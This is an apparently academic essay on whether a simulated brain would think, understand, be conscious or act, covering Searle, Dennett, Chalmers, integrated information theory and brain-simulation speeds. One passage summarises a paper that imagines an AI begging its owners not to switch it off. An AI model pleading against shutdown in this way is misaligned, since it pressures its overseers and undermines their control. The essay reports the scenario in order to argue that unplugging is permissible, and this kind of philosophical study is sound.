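In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1981) has three fictional students debate whether simulated thinking is thinking. Pat, who studies biology, says that "a simulation is a simulation is a simulation". Sandy, who studies philosophy, replies that Pat must then think computers' calculations are fake. Pat partly agrees, because a cash register gets the right answers but understands nothing. Sandy grants that a cash register doesn't have the feelings a child has while doing homework, but asks whether those feelings are part of what "calculation" means. If they are, Sandy argues, a program that truly calculated would have to make careless mistakes, write illegibly and doodle in the margin.

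Sandy's joke distinguishes simulating a person from simulating the task she is doing. A model of a shop assistant adding up a bill would include her boredom and her slips of the pen, while a model of the addition only needs to get from the prices to the total. The model of the assistant leaves out a great deal about her, but if it is accurate, it still produces a real total.

Sandy also argues, less convincingly, that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a storm could include people who would get wet in it. Chris, the third student, answers that this wouldn't make the storm really wet. Sandy eventually admits that it is "pretty silly" to call a simulated hurricane a hurricane, and returns to the subject of thought. The argument couldn't have settled the matter, because the simulated people get wet in a sense that matters only if simulated people can feel things.

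In a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books, Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, agreed with Searle that a program on paper has no causal powers. But he argued that a program running on a machine with the right connections can control an oil refinery, print pay cheques or guide nuclear missiles. Dennett wrote that the computer "really does control the refinery" rather than simulating control of it. He called such abilities *control powers* and argued that an artificial brain with all the control powers of a real one would have a mind in the only meaningful sense.

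In *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), the philosopher John Haugeland explained that chess, like sums, is medium-independent, which means that it depends on how its parts are organised and not on what they are made of. Two people can play with wooden pieces, with bottle tops or by post, provided they keep track of which piece is on which square and follow the rules. If a computer simulated a grandmaster's brain and displayed the move she would make, her opponent would face a real move and could lose the game, but simulating her body heat would not warm his hands.

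### Sorting the cases

Conscious Entities (2014) discusses an argument by a writer named O'Brien that uses roughly this distinction. O'Brien assumes that everything is physical and that a computer can simulate any physical process as precisely as anyone likes, and infers that a computer could be conscious. He answers the objection that simulated rain makes nobody wet by saying that simulation doesn't produce physical realities but does seem to work for abstract things. The blogger thinks this is basically right. But the reply leaves open whether consciousness is abstract, which O'Brien's argument requires.

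One way to sort the cases is to ask what each process produces, and whether an accurate simulation would produce it too.

| Process | What it produces | Would a simulation produce it? | What makes the case clear or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digestion | Nutrients from food | No | Something has to break down actual food |
| Heat | Energy in moving particles | No | A simulated candle and a simulated volcano may warm the room equally |
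| Arithmetic | A correct answer | Yes | Anyone can check the answer, though Searle denies that it means anything to the machine |
| Navigation | A route, then an arrival | The route only | Arriving takes a vehicle or legs |
| Chess | Legal moves, good or bad | Yes | The rules don't mention materials, but some deny that a program knows it is playing |
| Proof | Steps that follow from one another | Yes | A step is valid or invalid whoever wrote it |
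| Translation | A text with the same meaning | The text, yes | People disagree about whether a translator has to understand the text |
| Memory | Stored facts, and sometimes the sense of reliving an event | The facts, yes | Nobody can check for the reliving |
| Pain | Avoidance of injury, and a feeling | The avoidance, with a body | People disagree about whether the feeling is anything more than its effects |

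Digestion shows how easily this sorting can go wrong. Searle had written that a computer simulation of a stomach could not digest a real pizza. In their exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil replied that a properly designed artificial stomach could, and that he was proposing to build "functionally equivalent" brains in the same way. But an artificial stomach would work because it contained acid and enzymes, or something else that breaks food down, and a computer calculating how those chemicals behave would not break down the pizza. The artificial stomach would duplicate the powers of a real one, which Searle has always said is possible.

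The artificial stomach also shows that a process can work in several materials without being medium-independent. Birds and aircraft are made of different materials, but both have to push air downwards to fly. A simulated wing pushes no air. Searle's Martians suggest that he thinks of minds this way. On this view, many materials might produce a mind, but only if they have certain physical effects, and a program can run without having those effects.

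This weakens one of Sandy's better arguments in Hofstadter's dialogue. Sandy says that thought can take place in several billion physically different brains, so it must depend on the pattern and not the medium. But physical differences alone don't show this, since stomachs also differ from one another and digestion is not a pattern. Human brains differ mostly in their wiring and all use the same ion channels and neurotransmitters, so they are a poor test of whether the medium matters.

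Searle even disputes the example of addition. He writes that a computer that prints 4 when someone types "2 plus 2" has no idea that 4 means 4, and that people supply the meaning when they read the screen. He later argued that something is a computer only in relation to someone who treats its physical states as symbols. The philosopher John Preston points out that this later argument concedes less to Searle's opponents than the Chinese Room argument, which allowed that a machine really runs a program. Searle may be right that "adding" partly describes how people use a machine, but the machine would keep producing correct totals if everyone who could read them died, and anyone who later learned to read them could rely on them.

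### Where thinking belongs

Neither side can use hand-picked examples to settle whether simulated thinking is thinking. Searle groups thinking with lactation and photosynthesis because it is a biological phenomenon. But humans playing chess and ants finding their way are biological phenomena too. Programs can do both, so the fact that an ability first appeared in living tissue doesn't show that it needs living tissue.

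Searle also accuses his opponents of dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are separate things. In a 1982 review for The New York Review of Books, he attributed to Hofstadter and Dennett the view that the mind is an "abstract sort of thing" with no essential connection to the brain. He argues that separating the mind from the brain's biology brings back something like Descartes's separation of mind from matter. But chess has no essential connection to wood, and that doesn't make a chess game nonphysical. A game still needs some physical pieces or marks, just as a program needs some physical computer.

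Dennett says that anything with all the relevant causal powers of food is food, and Searle would surely agree. They disagree about which powers of a brain are relevant. Dennett assumes that only those affecting what the body does are relevant, which makes his conclusion almost inevitable. It would be better to ask about each capacity separately, because "thinking" covers several, and simulation reproduces some of them, as it does arithmetic, but not others, just as it does not reproduce heat.

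"Thinking" can mean solving problems, such as planning a journey or proving a theorem. It can also mean understanding what a problem is about, or having conscious experiences, so that thinking feels like something. These usually occur together in people, which is why everyday speech has one word for all three. A simulation might solve problems without understanding them or being conscious.

### Conscious experience

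The rebuttal is strongest here, because nobody has shown that experience depends only on how a system is organised. People can check a simulated sum by adding up the numbers again, but they have no similar way to check whether a simulated toothache hurts. An accurate model of the patient would produce reports of pain whether or not the pain was real.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist who believes that machines could be conscious, argues that any intelligent robot would have to exhibit something very much like consciousness, and that this something is what people mean by human consciousness, despite their intuitions. He grants that it seems possible for a computer to make exactly the same sensory discriminations as a person and experience nothing, but he argues against it.

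Dennett (1978), in *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, tried to answer sceptics by imagining in detail how someone would write a pain program. He found that no program could satisfy everything people believe about pain, because those beliefs contradict each other. For example, people think that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain and that pain is always awful, yet some patients on morphine say they still have the pain but no longer mind it. If the ordinary idea of pain contradicts itself, we can learn little about computers from their failure to match it.

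Searle holds that brains have a power to produce experience that goes beyond controlling the body. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett asked where the physical effects of that power show up. They can't show up in behaviour, because Searle allows that a machine without experience could behave in exactly the same way. Searle replied that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed, although they work differently inside. This answer is fair but incomplete. An engineer who opened the two engines would see the difference, but a neuroscientist who opened a brain and a computer would see many differences and not know which of them, if any, made one conscious and the other not. Searle himself described the brain processes that cause consciousness as largely unknown.

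Other critics, such as Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), argue that only a living body that maintains itself can have experiences. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* imagines an AI that perfectly mimics human emotion and begs its owners not to switch it off, and argues that unplugging it would be permissible because an AI is at best a "functional mimic". The argument relies on a form of idealism, which treats experience as fundamental and matter as the way it appears from outside. Most philosophers of mind reject idealism. But even without idealism, Bekkers and Ciaunica are right that the idea that the same mind could run on any suitable material is a debatable hypothesis that science hasn't established. Arguments about replacing neurons with chips one at a time support the idea, while integrated information theory, which links consciousness to a machine's physical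 wiring, counts against it.

### Understanding

Searle's argument is mainly about understanding. He says the room lacks intentionality, the property by which a thought is about something, such as hamburgers or the weather. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands English well, French less well and German even less, but he thinks a computer doesn't understand any language at all.

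The most common objection to Searle's argument is that the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system of man, rule book and notes might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The problem with this answer is that a person can carry out a process in his head that has a skill he lacks, so his ignorance doesn't prove that the skill is absent. In 1952 Alan Turing had written a chess program but had no machine that could run it, so he worked through the instructions on paper and played a game against a colleague. A clerk who had never heard of chess could have followed the same instructions, on paper or from memory, and made equally good moves without knowing that there was a game. ImperialViolet (2002), a programmer's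 blog, adds that such a person might start to notice patterns in the symbols and become quite good at the game, and asks at what point he would really be playing chess.

Dennett makes a related point about levels in his letter to The New York Review of Books. Searle had said that claiming Dennett understands English but his brain doesn't is like claiming Dennett digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. Dennett replied that Searle should change the verb to "enjoys", because a person enjoys a pizza, but anyone who looks for the part of the person that enjoys it will not find one.

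Searle replied that he had never denied that a whole can have properties its parts lack. His objection was that neither the man nor the whole room has any way to attach meanings to the symbols. This argument is stronger than the one about memorising the rule book because it applies to systems of any size. It doesn't apply in the same way to chess skill, which requires only good moves.

Haugeland's motto for the opposing view was that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. A calculator's rules refer only to the shapes of digits, but its designers chose rules that lead from true sums to true sums. Searle would say that the meaning is still in the designers' heads. To show that the symbols have no particular meaning of their own, he once imagined the man in the room getting bored and deciding that the Chinese symbols stood for chess moves. But few interpretations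 fit a long sequence of symbols. Several pages of answers about restaurants, read as chess moves, would almost certainly describe an illegal game. The pattern of the symbols therefore limits what they could mean, though perhaps not to a single meaning.

Many philosophers think something else is also needed, such as a history of contact with actual hamburgers. Searle considered giving the computer a robot body and decided it wouldn't help. But he never explained how neurons attach meanings to anything. He knew from his own case that brains do it, and he ruled out programs by his argument about syntax. The dispute about understanding is therefore unresolved. A simulated brain is a harder case for Searle than Schank's program was, because it would copy the processes that, in his own view, give a person's words their meaning.

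### Solving problems

The storm comparison is weakest when "thinking" means solving problems. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a simulation that accurately predicts the proof a mathematician will write has produced that proof. If the model of her brain is accurate enough, and someone gives it the problem and decodes the signals it would send to her hand, the written result is as valid as hers would have been, whether or not the process is called simulated.

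Searle doesn't deny any of this. He writes that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and he thinks a system could likewise have the input and output abilities of a native Chinese speaker without intentionality. In his reply to Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he argued that a mechanical robot controlled by a system of beer cans could in principle "simulate human behavior exactly" and have no mental states at all. Seventeen years later he told Kurzweil that his pocket calculator was better than he was at producing answers to arithmetic problems, though it had none of the conscious thoughts that go with solving them.

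Kurzweil argued that a system that didn't understand language could never answer questions convincingly for long, because a competent questioner would soon expose it. If he is right, good enough answers are evidence of understanding, and the Chinese Room couldn't exist. If Searle is right instead, a machine can do everything a person does in conversation without understanding, but its ability to answer questions isn't in doubt in either case.

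This matters much for AGI because most definitions of it are about ability. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Searle's robot could meet that definition, since anything that can behave exactly as people do can also do their jobs, and a faster version might do them better. Hales's definition, which compares AGI with the human mind, could refer to either an ability or an inner state. His argument from fire and flight refutes only the claim that a simulation would have the inner state.

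Searle sometimes wrote as if he had conceded nothing. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's “What Your Computer Can’t Know”*, quotes him as saying that superintelligent computers would have, literally speaking, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that there was therefore no real danger of their rising up and killing people. The first claim may be true in his sense of "intelligence", which requires a mind. But the conclusion about danger doesn't follow, because if the beer-can robot could match human behaviour exactly, it could also behave like a murderer.

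His concession covers only what is possible in principle. He never said that anyone would soon write a program that behaved like a person, or that copying a brain was a good way to do so, and an opponent of the brain-simulation argument can still dispute both claims. But someone who rejects premise 4 because simulated storms aren't wet, and concludes that AGI can't come from a simulated brain, has to define AGI as something that understands or feels.

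## When a computer running a brain model has the brain's causal organisation

Defenders of premise 4 often say that a simulated brain would have the same organisation as a real one. That may be true of the model's equations but not of the computer that runs them. A supercomputer's circuits fetch numbers, combine them and store the results, and their wiring looks nothing like a brain's. They might still share the brain's causal organisation, which is the pattern of how its parts affect one another's states. Whether they do depends on how the circuits work, not on what programmers call the numbers.

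Most people who argue about this want to know whether the machine would be conscious. Only some of their arguments also bear on whether it could solve problems.

### Four relations between a machine and a brain

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, add intrinsic realisation to the familiar relations of simulation, implementation and duplication:

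- *External simulation*: an observer reads the machine's states as representing the brain's.
- *Implementation*: the machine's physical states change in step with the states of a computation, for all the inputs and disturbances the computation covers.
- *Intrinsic realisation*: the machine implements the computation, and the states in the correspondence are the machine's own. Each group of physical states that counts as one computational state must make a real difference to how the machine behaves and responds to interference.
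- *Duplication*: the machine shares the brain's relevant physical make-up as well as its organisation.

Kanai and Ma illustrate the differences with a tiny system that holds two binary digits, x and y. At each step it receives a digit u and shows x as its output. It then updates both digits:

x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = 1 if exactly one of x(t) and u(t) is 1, and 0 otherwise

If x and y start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. A film of that run shows the same outputs. But if the second input had been 1, the system would have produced 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, while the film would still show 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

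A lookup table that lists the correct output for every possible sequence of inputs gets both runs right. If an experimenter forces y to 0 in the original system just after the first input of the original run, every later output is 0. The experimenter can't do this to the table, because no part of it holds y and affects later outputs. A machine with a register for each digit, updated by the same rule, responds to the interference just as the original system does.

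Kanai and Ma therefore compare systems by their inner workings as well as their outputs. Two states count as the same only if they would produce the same readings from every part after every possible input and intervention. The table below applies the four relations to a brain.

| | External simulation | Implementation | Intrinsic realisation | Duplication | Can it solve new problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
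| Film of brain activity | Yes, to a viewer who reads it that way | No | No | No | No |
| Complete lookup table | Yes | Of the brain's inputs and outputs, but not its inner steps | Not of the inner steps | No | Yes |
| Accurate neuron-by-neuron model on an ordinary computer | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes |

A complete lookup table for a brain is impossible to build. With just one yes-or-no input per millisecond, there are 2^300 possible sequences after 300 milliseconds, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Someone would also have to work out every answer in advance. But the imaginary table shows that a system could solve problems without intrinsically realising the brain's inner steps, although it would need to do more than a film, which plays the same way whatever the input.

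Kanai and Ma think that if consciousness is a matter of computation, it needs intrinsic realisation. They prove that if consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic organisation, and a machine realises the same organisation as a brain, then the machine has the same conscious properties. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The proof covers only systems that move between a finite number of states in separate steps without randomness, and it isn't obvious that brains work this way.

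The result still shows that "it's only a simulation" isn't an argument by itself. A machine that an observer regards as a simulation can also realise the brain's organisation, so a critic has to say what the machine lacks.

### A wall that runs a word processor

Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall matched the program's structure. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. If they are right, saying that a computer and a brain perform the same computation is trivial, because the wall performs it too.

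Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. Over four seconds, a wall passes through four physical states, no two exactly alike. Someone labels the wall's states in the first and third seconds A, and those in the second and fourth seconds B. Under those labels, the wall has gone through A, B, A, B. With a long enough list of labels, the same method can match the wall to a recorded run of a brain simulation.

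The usual reply, which the philosopher David Chalmers developed in the 1990s, is that an implementation must also be able to respond correctly to inputs that never occurred. A computer running WordStar would have shown a different letter if someone had pressed a different key, but the list of labels for the wall doesn't cover other keys. Chalmers also described a stricter kind of implementation, in which a computation's state has several components and each must correspond to its own part of the machine. This makes accidental matches much harder to find.

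Kanai and Ma require intrinsic realisation to close one remaining loophole. Without this requirement, an observer might invent a code that tracks a computation through every relevant input, even though it groups the system's states in ways that have no significance for how the system works.

The appeal to unused inputs has its own problem, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised in 1989. He imagined a machine, Olympia, that mechanically goes through one fixed run, with backup machinery that operates only if the input changes. Olympia implements the program only while the backup is connected. If consciousness depends on implementation, unplugging equipment that never moves could end an experience, which seems absurd. Kanai and Ma answer that only parts that help produce the machine's actual states count, so Olympia's backup was never relevant. In their two-digit system, the register for y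 takes part in the actual run and also determines what would have happened otherwise.

This puzzle is only about consciousness. The ability to solve problems includes what a system would do with problems other than the one it is working on, so it isn't strange that Olympia loses this ability when someone unplugs the backup.

### Whether the numbers in memory are the machine's own states

A running brain model can respond to stimuli that nobody has tried, so it easily passes the test that the wall fails. It is harder to say whether its simulated neurons correspond to real divisions in the hardware. *Are We Sims?* (Beisbart, 2014) examines this question because Nick Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a computer simulation assumes that hardware running a detailed brain simulation would be conscious.

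Beisbart grants, for the sake of argument, that anything with the right structure would be conscious, whatever its material. But he argues that an all-purpose computer shares very little of the brain's structure. Its overall states follow one another in the same order as the brain states they stand for, but its parts don't interact as neurons do. The computer may store a neuron's voltage in different places at different times. A new voltage results from the contents of a few registers and the stored program, which has no counterpart in the brain. In ordinary physical terms, he says, a computer simulating a brain is the same kind of system as one simulating a galaxy.

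Kanai and Ma could point out that a programmer can pause the simulation, change one neuron's voltage and watch the effect spread to connected neurons, wherever the computer stores the numbers. The voltage therefore seems to be a state that makes a real difference. Beisbart could reply that the programmer can find the voltage only by using the program's own record of where values are stored, so it isn't a natural property of the hardware. Kanai and Ma write that a conventional computer may or may not realise a brain's organisation.

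None of this affects the answers the computer gives. Computers move data around in memory all the time without changing the results of their calculations.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers has a separate argument that organisation is enough for consciousness. It goes like this:

1. A surgeon replaces one of a woman's neurons with a chip that sends the same outputs as the neuron would for every input.
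2. The rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she says and does exactly what she would have done anyway.
3. The surgeon repeats this until every neuron is a chip.
4. If the chips can't support consciousness, her experience must either vanish suddenly at some replacement or fade gradually.
5. It is hard to believe that one neuron could make the difference between full experience and none. If her experience faded, she would sincerely describe vivid colours while seeing hardly any, even though nothing was wrong with her reasoning.
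6. So her experience probably stays the same throughout.

Chalmers adds a version in which she has both a natural circuit and a chip circuit that do the same job, with a switch between them. If the two circuits produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change her experience without her noticing.

Step 5 assumes that people can't be so badly wrong about their own experience, so someone who thinks they can be may reject it. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objects to step 1 instead. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophy paper on brain-like hardware, quotes her 2024 book, where she writes that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate". She thinks such a duplicate would go well beyond Chalmers's electronic substitutes.

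Her objection is plausible because neurons exchange more than spikes. They release and absorb chemicals, including the neuropeptides that affect distant cells in the worm, and they grow and lose connections. A chip that sent only electrical pulses would leave the neighbouring cells without some of their normal inputs. The chip's designers would have to know which of a neuron's physical properties they could safely ignore. A post on The New Atlantis's website compares this with a computer that reads symbols from magnetised or painted tape. The computer's design determines whether the tape's magnetism or its colour matters, but nobody has a similar design for a neuron.

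Chirimuuta's objection is weaker against a complete simulation than against a brain that is half chips. Once the surgeon has replaced two neighbouring neurons, a number can represent the chemical message between them, and only the chips next to living tissue have to handle real chemicals. In a complete simulation, the only such boundary left is the one with the body. The replacements also needn't be perfect, since people think normally even though real neurons are noisy. But a model that leaves out chemical signals that matter will behave differently from the brain. So the objection, unlike most of the arguments about consciousness, could also be relevant to how well the model solves problems.

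### Building physical neurons

Some engineers build neuromorphic chips, whose parts work somewhat like neurons and synapses. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* is about whether such chips could duplicate a brain rather than simulate it.

The paper explains the difference with a simple model of a forest fire. The forest is a grid of squares. Each square is empty or holds an unburned or burning tree, and a burning tree sets its neighbours alight. A laptop simulates the fire by charging and discharging capacitors that stand for the squares. Students could also put candles on a chessboard and light them according to the model's rules. The candles really burn, but the students spread the fire by hand. If the students instead placed matches close enough to light one another, the fire would spread by itself. The matches would duplicate the forest fire, as far as the model describes it, because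 they have the properties the model includes and change through the same causal process.

The paper applies this definition to a model that Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman published in 2008, with a million neurons and half a billion synapses. According to that model, a duplicate brain needs six things:

1. vast numbers of parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses
2. spikes
3. dynamics based on the movement of ions
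4. synapses that dopamine and enzymes regulate
5. both short-term and long-term changes in the strength of synapses
6. the right connections

Separate devices already meet most of these six conditions between them, but no single device comes close to meeting them all. In 1991 Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas made a silicon circuit that responded to an injected current with much the same spikes as a real neuron from the cortex. In 2020 another team connected an artificial synapse to living cells, and the dopamine the cells released changed the synapse's strength.

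Duplicating only the brain's computations would be easier, because computations are medium-independent. The paper argues that this still requires a physical quantity that rises and falls in proportion to each quantity in the computation, and that digital computers don't meet this requirement. In a common code for storing numbers, changing a 1 to a 2 flips eight binary digits, while changing a 2 to a 4 flips only one. Both changes double the number, but no voltage in the memory doubles. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has flowed through it, can double its resistance when the strength of a synapse doubles. Analog chips with memristors could therefore duplicate small neural networks, and a set of wooden levers, strings and pulleys has already duplicated a very simple one. Digital neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi would not meet the requirement.

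This is a clear definition, but it isn't obvious why proportional quantities should matter to a mind. Kanai and Ma require only that a machine's states affect one another in the right ways, which voltages in a digital code might do. A machine also counts as a duplicate only relative to some model of the brain. The wooden levers duplicate a model in which each neuron adds up weighted inputs, and that model may omit whatever makes brains conscious.

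Proportional quantities seem unnecessary for problem-solving. A digital computer and an analog chip running the same network should give nearly the same answers, though the analog chip may use less energy.

### Integrated information theory

The most detailed case against simulated consciousness comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, the theory bases consciousness on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological. Its measure, Φ (phi), is how much causal power a physical system as a whole has over its own states, beyond the power of its parts taken separately.

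Integrated information theory allows that simulated brains could be intelligent. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) states that digital computers may in principle be able to emulate any function conscious humans perform, without experiencing anything like what people experience.

The journal version illustrates this with three circuits, each made of three on-off units. All three can do the job of a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins, and they pass through the same overall sequence of states. But their units are connected differently, so the theory gives them different causal structures and different amounts of Φ.

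In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a basic stored-program computer made of simple on-off units. The computer simulated another small system perfectly, but under the theory the two still differed in the experience they could support, whatever the simulated system did. They conclude that a computer might simulate every neuron in a person's brain and behave as she does without having her experience.

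Tononi and Koch give the main reason in *Consciousness* (2014). They accept that a computer running a simulation is as real as a brain, so the theory has to be applied to the computer's own circuits. Each part of a digital circuit exchanges signals with only a few others, while a neuron may connect to thousands. They therefore suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny systems, each with very little Φ. The program it runs doesn't affect this. *The Problem with Phi* describes their view that a neuromorphic machine with connections and dynamics like a brain's would be conscious.

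*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses the neuron-replacement argument against the theory. But Chalmers's version of the argument ends with billions of chips connected like neurons, which could have high Φ. To reach an ordinary supercomputer, the surgeon would also have to merge the chips into shared processors. Chalmers could repeat the argument for each merger, since the woman's behaviour still wouldn't change. Tononi and Koch would have to say that her experience disappeared at some point while she went on reporting it.

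The theory is also hard to test. If the two-digit system's registers are replaced with a long chain of parts, with a new pair for every step, no signal returns to where it started, but the outputs match the original's until the chain ends. Integrated information theory assigns no consciousness to a system without loops, so it must treat the two systems differently. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that no experiment based on what subjects say or do could show that this difference in treatment was right. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) defends the theory by arguing that its ability to explain human consciousness should decide the matter. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, thinks the theory fails a more basic requirement, that Φ should be large only for systems that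 seem conscious.

Kanai and Ma agree with Tononi that the relevant structure must belong to the system itself. They don't claim that his theory is false, but they raise two questions about its application to computers. First, the theory's supporters usually treat hardware elements as the computer's units. Kanai and Ma argue that this choice comes from outside the system, and that some combination of elements might better describe the computer's own organisation. Second, they question the theory's exclusion postulate, which says that a system can be conscious only at the scale where its integrated information is greatest. Without that postulate, a simulation might be conscious at the scale of its virtual neurons, whatever the computer's transistors were doing.

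This answer shows where the disagreement lies, but it doesn't show that a simulated brain would be conscious. Integrated information theory has a rule for choosing the scale, although the rule may be wrong. Kanai and Ma have no such rule, and they acknowledge that a system may have several intrinsic organisations at different scales. Until someone establishes which organisation matters for consciousness, nobody can use their definition to check whether a particular computer has it.

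## Whether a simulated brain could act in the world

According to premise 4, a running brain model would act as a brain does, as well as think. A computation changes the world only through its outputs, so its effects depend on what people connect those outputs to. Suppose a program accurately models a pilot's brain. It would fly an airliner if engineers connected its outputs to the controls, but if they connected them to a flight simulator, it would go through the same kind of steps without flying a real aircraft. Carboncopies' *How a Simulation of a Person's Mind Can Still Think*, an opinion piece, describes a simulation of human vision that recognises faces and decides whom to let in.

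### What acting requires

A brain model needs sensors to detect its surroundings and actuators, such as motors, to move things. It needs sensors even if it already has a good set of movements. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated fly that walks towards smells. When they turned the fly by 30 degrees at the start, it still reached 94 per cent of the odour sources. When they instead replayed the leg commands from an earlier run, without sensory correction, it reached 2 per cent.

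The signals must also be in a form the model can use. A camera produces brightness values, but a detailed model of a human brain would need spikes on about a million nerve fibres from each eye. Someone also has to convert the model's output from spikes meant for muscles into currents for motors. Even for a fly, these conversions are partly guesswork. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) let the sensors in a simulated fly's leg joints fire up to 200 times per second. That limit was a guess, and with a limit of 100 the leg showed no reflex.

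Finally, the model has to run fast enough for its reactions to be useful.

### The robot reply

Some of Searle's critics at Yale thought a body would also give a program understanding. Their *robot reply* to the Chinese Room puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera to see through and arms and legs to move. The robot could hammer nails and fetch hamburgers, so its symbols would be connected to real things.

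Searle answered that people who give this reply already concede that handling symbols isn't enough, because they add causal contact with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors. He doesn't know this, and he still understands no Chinese.

As with his beer-can robot, Searle denies that this one understands anything, but not that it could act.

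### Harnad on converting signals

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that Searle had dismissed the robot too quickly. His argument, which he set out in *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989), is about transducers, devices that convert one form of energy into another. The retina turns light into nerve signals, and a motor turns current into movement. Harnad's reasoning goes roughly like this:

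1. Seeing things and moving them requires transducers.
2. A program only turns symbols into other symbols. A simulated retina calculates what a retina would send to the brain, but no light falls on it.
3. So no program can see or move anything by itself.

This also shows a gap in Searle's answer. A man who receives symbols from a camera does only part of the robot's work. If he did the camera's part too, he would have to look at the scene himself, and then he would see it.

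Harnad's argument shows that a brain model in a computer with only simulated surroundings can't see or move anything outside the computer. The argument doesn't apply to a model connected to a real camera and motors, because the camera converts light into signals for the model and the motors convert its output into movement.

Harnad also suspected that much of the brain's interior continues the work of the senses in analog form, so what remains after removing the transducers might not be purely computational. If so, a camera would replace only the outermost part of what matters to a mind. This is less of a problem for whether a simulated brain could act. Once a microphone has converted a sound into numbers, a computer can filter it as accurately as an analog circuit can, and it can probably reproduce the brain's analog steps as accurately if someone knows what they are.

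### The real-time factor

The real-time factor is the computing time a simulation needs for each second of the target's time. At a factor of 1, a brain model keeps pace with a living brain. At 30, it runs 30 times slower, and a reaction that takes a person 200 milliseconds takes

0.2 seconds × 30 = 6 seconds.

A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels less than 6 metres in 200 milliseconds, but 167 metres in six seconds.

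The detailed mouse cortex on Fugaku runs at about this speed. Arkhipov told GeekWire that it needs up to 32 seconds per simulated second, and that models this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) includes some older runs with simpler neurons. Feng and colleagues report that the main computing stage of CerebroSim's test runs took about 2,900 seconds, but they don't give a real-time factor.

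Small networks now run much faster. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran a standard model of a small patch of cortex 22.7 times faster than real time. They used four Graphcore processors, machine-learning chips that keep memory next to each of their many cores. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) fitted a model of a male fly's entire central nervous system onto one low-cost FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure.

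| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Real-time factor | Computing time for a 200-millisecond reaction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 1.86 billion | K computer | About 2,480 | 8 minutes | *Digital Twin Brain* |
| Detailed mouse cortex | 9 million | Fugaku | Up to 32 | Up to 6.4 seconds | GeekWire |
| Simple mouse-sized cortex | 8 million | Blue Gene/L | 10 | 2 seconds | *Digital Twin Brain* |
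| Fly brain | 140,000 | Ordinary processor | 4.4 to 14 | 0.9 to 2.8 seconds | Ye |
| Fly brain | 140,000 | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.054 to 5.8 | 0.01 to 1.2 seconds | Ye |
| Fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | One FPGA | 0.87 on average | 0.17 seconds | Ye |
| Patch of cortex | 77,000 | Four Graphcore processors | 0.044 | 0.009 seconds | Schöfmann and colleagues |

These speeds don't allow a fair comparison of the machines, because the models differ in detail and a network with more spikes takes longer to compute. The Loihi chips, for example, ran from 18 times faster than real time to almost six times slower, depending on how active the simulated fly brain was.

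Adding processors doesn't always speed up a simulation, because they have to exchange spikes at every step. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four processors to eight, the speed fell from 22.7 times real time to at most 15.6 times.

An average below 1 isn't quite enough for a robot either, since a late signal may be useless even if the computer catches up afterwards. Ye's chip finished every 100-millisecond stretch of its main test on time, but about 8 per cent of its 0.1-millisecond steps overran during one test image, and a completely white image made it fall behind real time. Ye hasn't yet connected the chip to a body. *Dynamic neural manifolds for flexible closed-loop control on neuromorphic hardware* (2026) reports that a much smaller control network, with 500 neurons, finished each step well within its one-millisecond limit on SpiNNaker 2, another brain-inspired chip.

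Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* that robots need real-time speed, while research on learning and development needs faster simulation because those processes take hours or days. At 22.7 times real time, simulating a day of activity takes just over an hour.

### Worms and flies in simulated bodies

Most attempts to give a nervous-system model a body have used a simulated body. This removes the speed problem, because the computer can pause the body while the brain model catches up.

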